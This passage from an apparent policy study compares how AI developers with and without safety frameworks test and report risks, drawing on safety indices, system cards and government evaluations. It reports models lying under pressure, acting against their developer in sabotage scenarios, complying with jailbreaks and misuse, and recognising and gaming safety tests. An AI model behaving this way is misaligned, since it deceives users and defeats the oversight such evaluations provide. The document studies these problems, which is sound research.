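| Limit on lying in MASK | Under 1 in 2 | Under 1 in 2 | None given |
| Benefits can outweigh a bad test result | Yes | Yes | Clause removed |

xAI (2025) published a version of its framework dated 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, and stated in it that the company complied with the law. Most of the text is copied from the August version, including a stray footnote and page number in the middle of a sentence. In the substantive additions, xAI requires employees it calls "risk owners" to carry out periodic audits and says it reviews catastrophic risks before using a model extensively inside the company. It also broadened its definition of a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths to the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, with $1 billion in damage as the alternative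 in both versions.

In June 2026, xAI (2026) changed its framework much more. It adopted the four risk areas in the EU's Code, extended its security planning to government-backed thieves, and made an acceptable level of risk a condition for releasing a model. The new framework is stricter than the old one on these points.

But the June framework drops the two numerical limits. xAI writes that it compares each model with "risk tiers" and adds a safety margin, but it doesn't give the tiers or name the person who decides whether a model is acceptable. Outsiders could use the August framework and the card for Grok Code Fast 1 to see that the model's 71.9% exceeded the 50% limit. With only the June framework, they could not catch the same failure. The change fits the worry that companies facing fines for broken promises will make vaguer ones, though xAI may also have realised that its MASK limit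 was a bad measure.

### What xAI reported about Grok 4.20

By spring 2026, xAI was publishing much more about its tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes an automated audit that put the model in detailed invented scenarios and counted how often it behaved badly. The company also gave unnamed outside evaluators an early version to test for deception and scheming. Lower figures are better throughout the table.

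| Behaviour | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 27% |
| Encourages a user's delusions | 4% | 2% |
| Acts against xAI in sabotage scenarios | 12% | 4% |
| Cooperates with misuse in chat | 19% | 14% |
| Cooperates with misuse as an agent | 16% | 18% |
| Cooperates with misuse when its standing instructions encourage it | 16% | 32% |

xAI thinks Grok 4.20 may lie less because it follows instructions better, and it gives the same reason for the doubling in the last row. If so, the lower MASK score reflects a more obedient model, and obedience is dangerous when the instructions are bad. In a separate test of openly malicious tasks such as fraud and cybercrime, the violation rate was 30%, compared with the 14% that xAI had reported for Grok 4.

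In the framework then in force, xAI had promised to keep its models from answering more than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI reports only that its filter refuses "almost all" direct requests of this kind, so readers can't tell whether the model met the limit.

In its discussion of biology, xAI also wrongly writes that Grok 4.20 does worse than humans on questions about gene cloning. The card's own results are 67% for the model and 60% for the humans. The error understates the model's measured ability in a dangerous field. It is probably an oversight, but a careful internal review should have caught it.

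xAI reasoned that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase the risk from hacking because it was no better at hacking than the best existing models. DeepSeek later reasoned in much the same way.

The Grok 4.20 card is still a large improvement on July 2025, when xAI published nothing. xAI released it after adopting its framework, but also after SB 53 began to require summaries of risk assessments, so the improvement can't be attributed to the framework alone.

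xAI's corporate structure was changing too. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described the company's merger with Musk's rocket business in February. In May, according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026), Musk said the AI business would simply become SpaceXAI. By October it was calling itself SpaceXSI in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), although its legal name was still SpaceXAI LLC. A change of owner can affect staff, budgets and priorities, so it is one more possible cause of any change in safety practice during 2026.

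New models followed quickly. Grok 4.5 was due for public release on 9 July (PYMNTS, *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model*, 2026). Grok 4.6 came out in August (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026), and Grok 4.7 in September. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company announced record scores for Grok 4.7 on two benchmarks of how well a model blocks malicious requests, one for biology and one for cybersecurity. This suggests that xAI now considers these safeguards worth advertising. Under its June framework, the company must evaluate a model before releasing it to the public but must carry out a full risk assessment only once a year, so three releases in eleven weeks could all fall between two full assessments.

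### Harms the framework did not cover

xAI's biggest scandal involved sexualized images rather than weapons or loss of control. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a global uproar over the widespread use of Grok to undress people digitally. Lieff Cabraser, the law firm behind a class action on behalf of minors, alleges in *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026) that xAI knowingly designed and profited from an image generator that people used to make sexual images of children. In December 2026, MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported that the state had sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that they ignored warnings from staff.

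The scandal counts against the idea that adoption came with a broader change in safety culture at xAI. It is easy to foresee that people will misuse an image generator to make sexual pictures, and a company that had become more careful in general should have been better prepared. The scandal is not evidence that xAI broke its own policy, because none of its three frameworks lists sexual images of real people among its main risks.

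A lawsuit by former employee Devin Kim bears more directly on xAI's culture. Kim joined the company in 2024 and later led work on research tools for Grok. He alleges that he repeatedly warned that xAI was neglecting safety, and that it then fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his findings to the company's leaders. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*).

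Kim mostly blames xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba rather than Musk. According to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026), the complaint alleges that Ba ignored Musk's direction to obey the law and put safety processes in place, and that he tried to avoid EU-required safety testing for "Grok Code 1", apparently the same coding model that exceeded the MASK limit. No court had tested these claims when the reports appeared, and xAI and SpaceX had not responded to them.

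If Kim is right, Musk's views did not determine what the people running the work did, which helps explain how a company whose founder fears AI could release Grok 4 without a safety report. Kim's account would also cast doubt on the August framework, in which xAI said that employees could report breaches anonymously and that it would protect them from retaliation. Kim was due to give the presentation less than four weeks after xAI published that promise.

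### xAI beside the companies without frameworks

In the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, xAI scored 0.65 overall, almost the same as the non-adopters' average of 0.64. It was ahead in some domains and behind in others, based on the domain grades converted back into numbers.

| Domain | xAI | Non-adopters' mean | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 0.7 | 0.00 | 1.3 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.0 | 0.35 | 1.7 |
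| Information Sharing | 1.0 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| Current Harms | 0.0 | 1.02 | 0.7 |
| Governance and Accountability | 0.0 | 0.18 | 1.3 |
| Existential Safety | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

xAI's clear leads are in the two domains closest to what a framework asks for, testing and the framework itself. In the other four domains it averages 0.25 and the non-adopters average 0.51. This is what one would expect if adoption led a company to test and document its models but left the rest of its conduct alone.

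Even the lead in testing is small. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, which had no data on whether the model could automate AI research. The Institute also found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision. The release of Grok Code Fast 1 illustrates the problem.

xAI's overall score fell by almost half between the winter and summer editions, while the company had a framework in force. Part of that fall may come from a change in the Index, because the Institute added two indicators to Current Harms for the summer edition, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. The image scandal was bound to hurt xAI on the first.

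xAI does better on the benchmarks. Its model beats the non-adopters' average on all three from the earlier comparison, though only slightly on two. Its large lead is on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, which includes a test of honesty under pressure, and xAI had made such a test one of its conditions for release. A framework can lead a developer to improve on whatever the framework measures. If that happened here, it would be a real effect, although the improvement may not extend beyond the test.

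### Meta tested before it had a framework

Meta's record before February 2025 was much fuller than xAI's. Besides its work on the White House commitments, it released CyberSecEval, a public set of tests for cybersecurity risks in language models, in December 2023.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two experiments in which Meta tested whether its new model would help people cause harm. In one, 62 Meta employees attempted hacking challenges, first with only the internet and then with Llama 3 as well. In the other, pairs of people spent six hours planning a fictional biological or chemical attack, some with only the internet and others with the model too. Meta found no significant benefit in either experiment.

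Meta ran trials with human participants before it had a framework. After adopting one, it reported no such trials for its flagship model in the 2026 Index, and no other developer reported any either. A comparison that began in February 2025 would miss the earlier trials and could make the framework appear responsible for tests that Meta already knew how to run.

Meta's framework, published that month, sorted models into moderate, high and critical risk. Meta said it would not release a high-risk model and would stop developing a critical one. Two months later it released Llama 4, its first major release under the framework, with less evidence than it had provided for Llama 3. In the model card, Meta described its tests for weapons and cyberattacks in a few paragraphs and gave conclusions without scores. Nothing about Llama 4 suggests that adoption had an immediate effect, though two months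 may be too short for a new policy to change a nearly finished model.

### Muse Spark and its rival explanations

A year later, in its safety report for Muse Spark, Meta covered deception and the automation of AI research, which were not among the risks in its original framework. It also named eight outside testers, more than any other company in the Index. Meta had revised the framework itself by 2026, and the Future of Life Institute credits the company with new provisions on loss of control.

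Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the Index, but the reviewers noted that it had not tested for manipulation. One considered the framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks despite its "strong threat modeling". The reviewers also found that the framework did not disclose thresholds and gave the board no power over deployment. Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Meta had weakened its earlier promise to pause.

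The revised framework may have led to the broader tests, but at least three other things changed between Llama 4 and Muse Spark. In the summer of 2025, Meta put its AI work under a new division led by Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, who recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Any who had helped write system cards at those companies would probably have brought the practice with them. The new managers could also have changed both the tests and the framework, in which case neither caused the other.

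Meta also kept the weights of Muse Spark private, after years of releasing the weights of its Llama models. This change made safeguards more useful, but it explains the testing less well, because a developer that publishes its weights can't take them back and so has more reason to test beforehand. Meta ran its Llama 3 trials for a model whose weights it planned to publish.

SB 53 is the simplest explanation for why the report exists, since publishing one is a natural way to comply with the law's disclosure rules. But the law doesn't require any outside testers, let alone eight, so it explains the report's breadth less well.

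### One framework date, two different companies

xAI and Meta both signed the Seoul pledge, first published in the same month, and now have the same duties under California law. By summer 2026 their scores were 0.67 apart, nearly twice the gap between the average late adopter and the average non-adopter. Neither SB 53 nor the date of adoption can explain that difference. Fuller documents may account for some of it, but SaferAI scored Meta's framework only five points above xAI's, which seems too small a difference to account for eight named outside testers at one company and none at the other. Meta's longer experience of testing and its new staff are more convincing explanations.

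The scores can't separate these causes further. A difference-in-differences study would need scores from before the two companies adopted their safety frameworks, but both editions of the Index discussed here came out afterward. The Index had also changed its indicators, and each company had changed its leadership or owner.

xAI published a framework and then released a model that failed the company's main test for loss of control, so publishing a framework does not necessarily make a developer careful. But two cases are too few to show that frameworks do nothing. xAI's filters began to work soon after the company described them publicly, and both xAI and Meta were reporting more dangerous-capability evaluations in 2026 than they had just after adopting their frameworks.

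The companies' wider conduct did not improve to match. Meta got a D- for Current Harms in the same edition that praised its testing, and the Future of Life Institute criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which undermined an otherwise reasonable whistleblowing policy. xAI failed both Current Harms and Governance. For a late adopter, a framework may well bring more tests and longer documents without much changing how the company treats users or critics on its own staff.

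## What do developers without a framework do?

Meta and xAI have both adopted frameworks, though late, so neither shows what a leading developer does without one today. The closest examples are Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, the four companies that had no framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. DeepSeek's December policy came too late to affect the conduct described here.

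These companies aren't a fair stand-in for Anthropic or OpenAI without a framework, because they differ in other ways that affect safety. They work under different laws, their models are less capable, and they release the weights of many of those models. But Z.ai and Alibaba have both done things that people might credit to a framework if either company had one.

### Z.ai held back a model

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published no results on the model's hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking by attackers, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body.

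Z.ai acted differently two months later, when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Z.ai also limited the most sensitive features to vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

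Z.ai had no framework in either June or August. The obvious change between those months was that its model became good enough at hacking to worry the company. The non-adopters' poor record on testing may therefore be partly due to their having had less dangerous models to test.

The delay was also a much weaker safeguard than some adopters use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Z.ai, by contrast, released the weights to everyone after the two weeks, and it does not appear to have said in advance what test result would have made it keep them private. A good framework would have specified such a result, and without it outsiders can't tell whether the testing could have stopped the release.

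The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with some useful systems for responding to incidents and for reducing threats when staff use its models internally. The institute also considers Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers.

### What Alibaba and DeepSeek publish

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* summarises a report by Alibaba on how it aligns its models, attacks them to find weaknesses and screens their content. The team that builds its Qwen models handles safety within the model, and a separate Alibaba security team adds further safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. But none of this is a published test of whether Qwen could help someone build a weapon. Alibaba releases the weights of many Qwen models and keeps some of its strongest ones private.

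DeepSeek releases the weights of its main models and disclosed less about safety before its December policy. When the Institute listed each company's recent progress, it reported none for DeepSeek. However, DeepSeek has done some safety testing, and it reported in 2025 that its R1 model was about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o without filters, and safer with the filters DeepSeek uses in its own service.

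Such disclosures are rare in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, and only nine had one by launch. This 3.6% rate probably makes the companies look worse than they are, since the 857 releases must include many minor variants and some models too old to be dangerous. The article gives no equivalent figure for American developers.

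Some testing happens out of public view. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models. The institute's tests have found serious risks, but ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, notes that most of the results don't identify the models. A Chinese company may therefore know of a weakness in its model that the public can't trace to that model.

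### What Chinese rules require

A company without a safety framework may still be regulated. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traced the measures to earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and identified control of information as a central aim of all three.

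The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, describes what the assessment should involve. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", including incitement to subversion and promotion of terrorism
- discrimination
- commercial wrongdoing, such as stealing trade secrets
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine

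The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. It also keeps one set of questions the model should refuse and another it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The standard is officially a recommendation, but it is a practical guide to passing the assessment.

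These tests check a service's responses, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could do if someone got past its refusals. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent could pass the Chinese test even if the underlying model could produce accurate instructions. This difference is important for a company that releases its models' weights, because users can remove the refusals.

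Since September 2025, companies in China have also had to label AI-generated content with visible notices and hidden data in the file. Much of the recent enforcement concerns this duty, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, penalised the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations.

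China's official guidance goes much further than its binding rules. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, issued under the regulator's direction in September 2024, warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, issued a year later, added a principle of "preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that Version 2.0 contains more than 30 measures for different stages of a model's life, such as being able to roll a model back to an earlier version during development.

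Despite its name, this document is government guidance, not a company's safety framework. Version 2.0 warns that open-source models will make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) calls its technical remedies "unsatisfying", since it only recommends stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from open-source models. Version 3.0, published in September 2026, extends to AI agents and open-source models.

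| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Main concerns | Requires tests for weapons or loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Yes | Illegal content, discrimination, privacy | No |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended | 31 risks, mostly in content and data | No |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Yes | Identifying AI-generated content | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | No | Misuse and loss of control, among many others | No, though it discusses both |

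China has started to write more specific guidance. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, in which they told developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour and named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. A Chinese official said in August that the country was speeding up research into a broader AI law. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Beijing may also set different rules for open models depending on their risk. But no binding national rule yet requires a developer to test whether its model could help make a biological weapon or escape human control.

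The forum post *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that a Chinese law at least as strong as California's SB 53 would be a credible signal of seriousness to American leaders. It also says all of China's leading developers have worse safety and transparency practices than xAI. The summer 2026 Index supports that comparison for testing but not overall, because Z.ai and Alibaba both ranked above xAI.

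### Promises without thresholds

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), also signed voluntary safety commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and be more open about risks. The commitments contain no capability thresholds or conditions under which a company must halt a release, so they are closer to the pledges American companies made to the White House than to a safety framework.

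The closest Chinese equivalent to a full framework came from outside the large companies. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It covers risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. A "yellow line" marks the point where a model needs closer attention, and a "red line" marks a risk that the developer should not accept.

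The Laboratory then applied the framework to about 20 Chinese and Western models. It found that none had crossed a red line and that most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. For biology and chemistry, it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line. The newsletter Import AI observed that the findings were similar to those of Western developers. This is good evidence that Chinese researchers know how to run such tests and take the same dangers seriously. So a national shortage of expertise can't explain why Alibaba or DeepSeek published so little.

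None of the large Chinese developers appears to have adopted this framework as its own policy, so nobody at those companies has to act when a model crosses a threshold. Concordia AI does monitor the models from outside, though. Its newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in August 2026 that risk scores on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

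### What American government testers found

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is the most detailed government evaluation of a non-adopter's model. CAISI measured hacking ability with ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of 16 milestones that it reaches across the tasks. CAISI also used CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles.

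| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. In a test that April, CAISI had found DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier.

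A model that lags by six months can still be harmful. According to the Future of Life Institute's evidence from late 2025, OpenAI was treating GPT-5, the predecessor of GPT-5.2, as having reached its High threshold for biological and chemical risks. It had added filters to monitor conversations and was acting against offending accounts. If GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.2 in biology as well as overall, OpenAI's framework would have required extra safeguards for a model like it. Z.ai reported no safeguard tests. The match in biology is an inference, because CAISI did not publish a comparison of the two models' biological knowledge. Comparing these two models is still more informative than comparing each company's newest model, because their overall capabilities are roughly equal.

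The results for GLM-5.2's safeguards were mixed. CAISI sent it 30 openly malicious hacking requests, both directly and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the model refused most of them. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks that required it to develop a working attack step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. None of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked it when it worked as an agent with emails, calendars and documents.

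The American models had an advantage in the safeguard tests because CAISI ran them as the public gets them, with their developers' filters in place. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without Z.ai's filters, and acknowledges that Z.ai's service might give different results. This is the right test of how much protection a model has once its weights are public, but it partly measures the decision to release them. An American company that released its model's weights would lose these filters too.

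The newer test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which CAISI ran with the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, covered only cyber risks. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The earlier report had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, so differences of two or three points between reports mean little. Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot released the weights anyway, and did not filter cyber data out of the training until its next model, in October.

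#### Is CAISI a neutral judge?

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and the US government regards Chinese AI as a commercial and military rival. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. CAISI also measures how often Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, as it did for Kimi K2 Thinking (2025). Repeating those talking points may concern the US government, but it has little to do with weapons or loss of control.

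Politics also seems to affect what gets published. A former US diplomat writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the government then held the results for months because Commerce Department leaders were indecisive. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has since warned in a report about the spread of Chinese models and recommended building an American alternative.

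None of this makes the measurements wrong. CAISI reproduced some of Z.ai's own benchmark scores to check that it had set the model up properly, and it reported results favorable to the company, such as the model's resistance to hijacking. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the ExploitBench test, but the biology and hijacking tests are private, so outsiders have to take those results more on trust.

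### Why does Alibaba do so well?

Alibaba's model had the best HELM Safety score in the Index, 0.98, while DeepSeek's scored 0.80. Neither company had a framework at the time, and both had signed the same industry commitments and answer to the same regulator. Frameworks and Chinese law are therefore poor explanations for the difference.

DeepSeek's filters could explain part of the difference between its benchmark results and Alibaba's. Chinese regulators assess the service the public uses, so a company can satisfy them with filters around the model and still release the weights of a model that refuses much less without them. DeepSeek's own report on R1 fits this explanation. Alibaba seems to put more of its safety work into the model itself, which helps on a benchmark that tests the model without the company's filters.

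Safety scores can also vary widely between models from the same company. The testing company Holistic AI found that one of Alibaba's Qwen models resisted 84% of jailbreak attempts and another only 32%, while a DeepSeek model resisted 87%, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. The 52-point gap between the two Qwen models is larger than the gap between Alibaba and DeepSeek on HELM Safety. One flagship model's score is therefore weak evidence for judging a whole company, whether or not it has a framework.

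Alibaba's good score may partly be a spillover from American developers that adopted frameworks. The House committee alleges that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models comes from capabilities extracted from American ones, which Beijing denies. A model trained on answers from Claude or ChatGPT could pick up their refusals as well as their skills. There is no direct evidence that the Alibaba model in the Index learned to refuse this way.

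Test scores may also overstate how safely these models behave in ordinary use. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models almost never recognised safety tests at first, but within months did so nearly as often as American models. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

Whatever the cause, Alibaba's lead hardly carries over to more serious dangers. On the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, which includes dangerous virology questions, Alibaba was only about four points ahead of DeepSeek, and its average leaves out a test that DeepSeek did badly on. Companies have commercial reasons to make their models refuse plainly harmful requests and avoid biased answers, whether or not they worry about catastrophe. Alibaba's example shows that a company can do this without a framework.

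### Mistral is not Chinese

Mistral, based in Paris, had the lowest overall score in the Index and failed five of the six domains. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and operates in the European Union, which regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. So Chinese secrecy or Chinese law alone can't explain why some developers lack a framework and published tests.

A simpler explanation is that Mistral doesn't think its models are dangerous enough to need such tests. Its leaders play down the risks of advanced AI, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* says the company does not compete at the frontier. A framework written for the most capable models might require little of a developer behind the frontier. But Mistral also did worst on tests of ordinary harmful requests, and being behind the frontier doesn't justify that result.

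Mistral's score on AIR-Bench was about half that of the lowest-scoring Chinese company. This is roughly what we would expect if China's content rules lead companies to train their models to refuse, since Mistral doesn't have to pass the assessment that China requires before launch. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one European company, which also leaves more of the filtering to its customers. European law may change Mistral's behaviour. Under the AI Act, the EU could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, two months after the Index's evidence cutoff.

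### Would an American developer behave like this?

These four companies are a misleading stand-in for an American developer without a framework, and the direction of the error depends on the measure. The Chinese companies probably do better at refusing ordinary harmful requests than such a developer would, because they have to pass a content assessment that has no American equivalent. Comparing them with the adopters on refusals would then understate the effect of frameworks.

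On tests for weapons and cyberattacks, the error is probably in the other direction. The four non-adopters had no such tests on record in June 2026, which probably understates how much testing an American developer would do without a framework. Such a developer recruits from the same pool of researchers as Anthropic and OpenAI, and its customers and critics expect a system card with each major release. Meta's 2024 trials with human participants suggest that it would feel some pressure to test even without a framework.

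The four cases are more useful for testing sweeping claims. GLM-5.3 counts against the claim that only a framework can make a company delay a dangerous model. Three companies under China's detailed rules had published no tests for biological weapons, which counts against the expectation that general AI regulation will bring about such tests. But the four cases don't provide a typical figure for an American company without a framework, and neither do Meta and xAI, which behaved too differently from each other before their final frameworks.

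## Which research designs could separate policy from culture?

Nobody can observe how an adopter would have behaved without its framework, so every research design has to rely on an assumption about what would have happened. The AI Safety Index contains enough data to try several designs on real companies.

### An outcome that frameworks should leave alone

Suppose people who get a flu vaccine also have fewer broken bones. Since the vaccine can't protect bones, it's more likely that healthier or more careful people chose to get it, and they would probably have caught less flu anyway. Broken bones are a negative-control outcome, meaning one the treatment should not affect, so a difference in them must come from something else.

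Honesty could serve the same purpose for safety frameworks, which focus on dangers such as biological weapons and cover truthfulness less. If careful companies simply build better-behaved models, companies with frameworks should lead by about the same amount on honesty and on biological weapons safety. If the frameworks are responsible, the lead should be much larger on biological weapons safety.

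The Center for AI Safety's dashboard tests both, but its virology scores are easy to misread because two sources describe them in opposite ways. The Future of Life Institute describes them as the rate at which models refuse hazardous questions, which would make a high score good. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes them as a model's usefulness at answering such questions, with lower scores being safer. The Center's description fits how the dashboard average is calculated. Anthropic's average of 34.8, the best of all, is the plain mean of its six scores, including 42.3 for virology, so a lower virology score improves the average. A score of 100 apparently means that the model refused nothing.

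Lower is better in every column of this table, and Meta is again missing.

| Developer | Hazardous virology | Lying under pressure | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 42.3 | 17.1 | 28.1 |
| OpenAI | 84.0 | 9.9 | 41.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 99.5 | 53.8 | 50.3 |
| xAI | 43.9 | 48.3 | 42.5 |
| **Adopters' mean** | **67.4** | **32.3** | **40.7** |
| Z.ai | 98.4 | 15.8 | 58.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 99.5 | 38.5 | 66.3 |
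| DeepSeek | 100.0 | 32.6 | 57.1 |
| Mistral | 100.0 | 58.6 | 80.5 |
| **Non-adopters' mean** | **99.5** | **36.4** | **65.6** |

Adopters lead by 32 points on virology and by only 4 on honesty, as one would expect if frameworks were responsible, but most of the virology gap comes from Anthropic and xAI. The other two adopters average 91.8, and counting only them reduces the gap to about 8 points. Google DeepMind has had a framework since May 2024, and its model scores the same as Alibaba's.

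The evidence for this design is the 28-point difference between the two gaps. Of the 70 ways to label four of the eight companies as adopters, 7 (10%) would produce a difference at least that large, so chance is a reasonable explanation.

Honesty is also a flawed control, because xAI's framework covers it. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) contains the limit on lying that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded, and the company kept that limit in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the version in force when the Institute collected these scores in May 2026. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company uses a language model during training to judge how severe a bad behaviour is, then reduces the reward accordingly. If the framework made Grok more honest, part of the honesty gap would be an effect of frameworks, and subtracting the whole gap would understate that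 effect.

There is little sign of this in the scores. Grok 4.3 did worse on honesty than three of the four non-adopters. xAI's good dashboard average comes mainly from virology and from a test of wanton harm in text adventure games, where it scored 3.9 and every other score was at least 17. The framework could have produced the virology result, though, since in it xAI names the test that supplies the dashboard's virology questions and promises filters on nearby subjects.

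The honesty gap also depends on when it is measured. Scores in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition put the same four adopters 17 points ahead of the three Chinese companies on honesty, but by May 2026 the adopters were 3 points behind. The largest change was at Z.ai, which improved from 42.7 to 15.8 without a framework. The virology gap between the same companies barely changed, from 30 points to 32.

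Overconfidence is a better control because frameworks don't usually address it. The test compares a model's stated confidence on difficult academic questions with how often it is right. Every adopter did better than every non-adopter, a clearer split than on virology. So something besides frameworks separates the two groups, though it may be capability more than culture, since a model that answers more questions correctly has less room to be overconfident.

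Better data would not fix the problem with the design's assumption that culture improves work on biological risks and honesty equally. A company whose leaders fear an engineered pandemic would work on biological risks first, with or without a framework. Frameworks cover the dangers that the people who write them worry about, so a company's lead on those dangers could come from either its policy or its culture.

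### xAI before and after its framework

Comparing a company before and after it adopts a safety framework removes the influence of any part of its culture that stayed the same. Difference-in-differences makes this comparison, then subtracts the change at companies that did not adopt a framework, to account for anything else that may have changed every company's scores.

xAI published its final framework on 20 August 2025, between two editions of the Index. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for the Summer 2025 edition from March to June and for the Winter edition until 8 November. Z.ai and DeepSeek had no framework in either period, so they can serve as the comparison:

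$$\underbrace{(1.17-1.23)}_{\text{change at xAI}}-\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1.12-0.62)+(1.02-0.37)\big]}_{\text{average change at Z.ai and DeepSeek}}\approx-0.64$$

If the comparison is taken literally, adopting a framework lowered xAI's score by 0.64 points. xAI's overall grade stayed at D, while the two comparison companies rose from F to D. This interpretation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without a framework, xAI's score would have changed by the same amount as the comparison companies' scores.

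| Domain | xAI | Z.ai | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | F to D | F to D+ | F to D |
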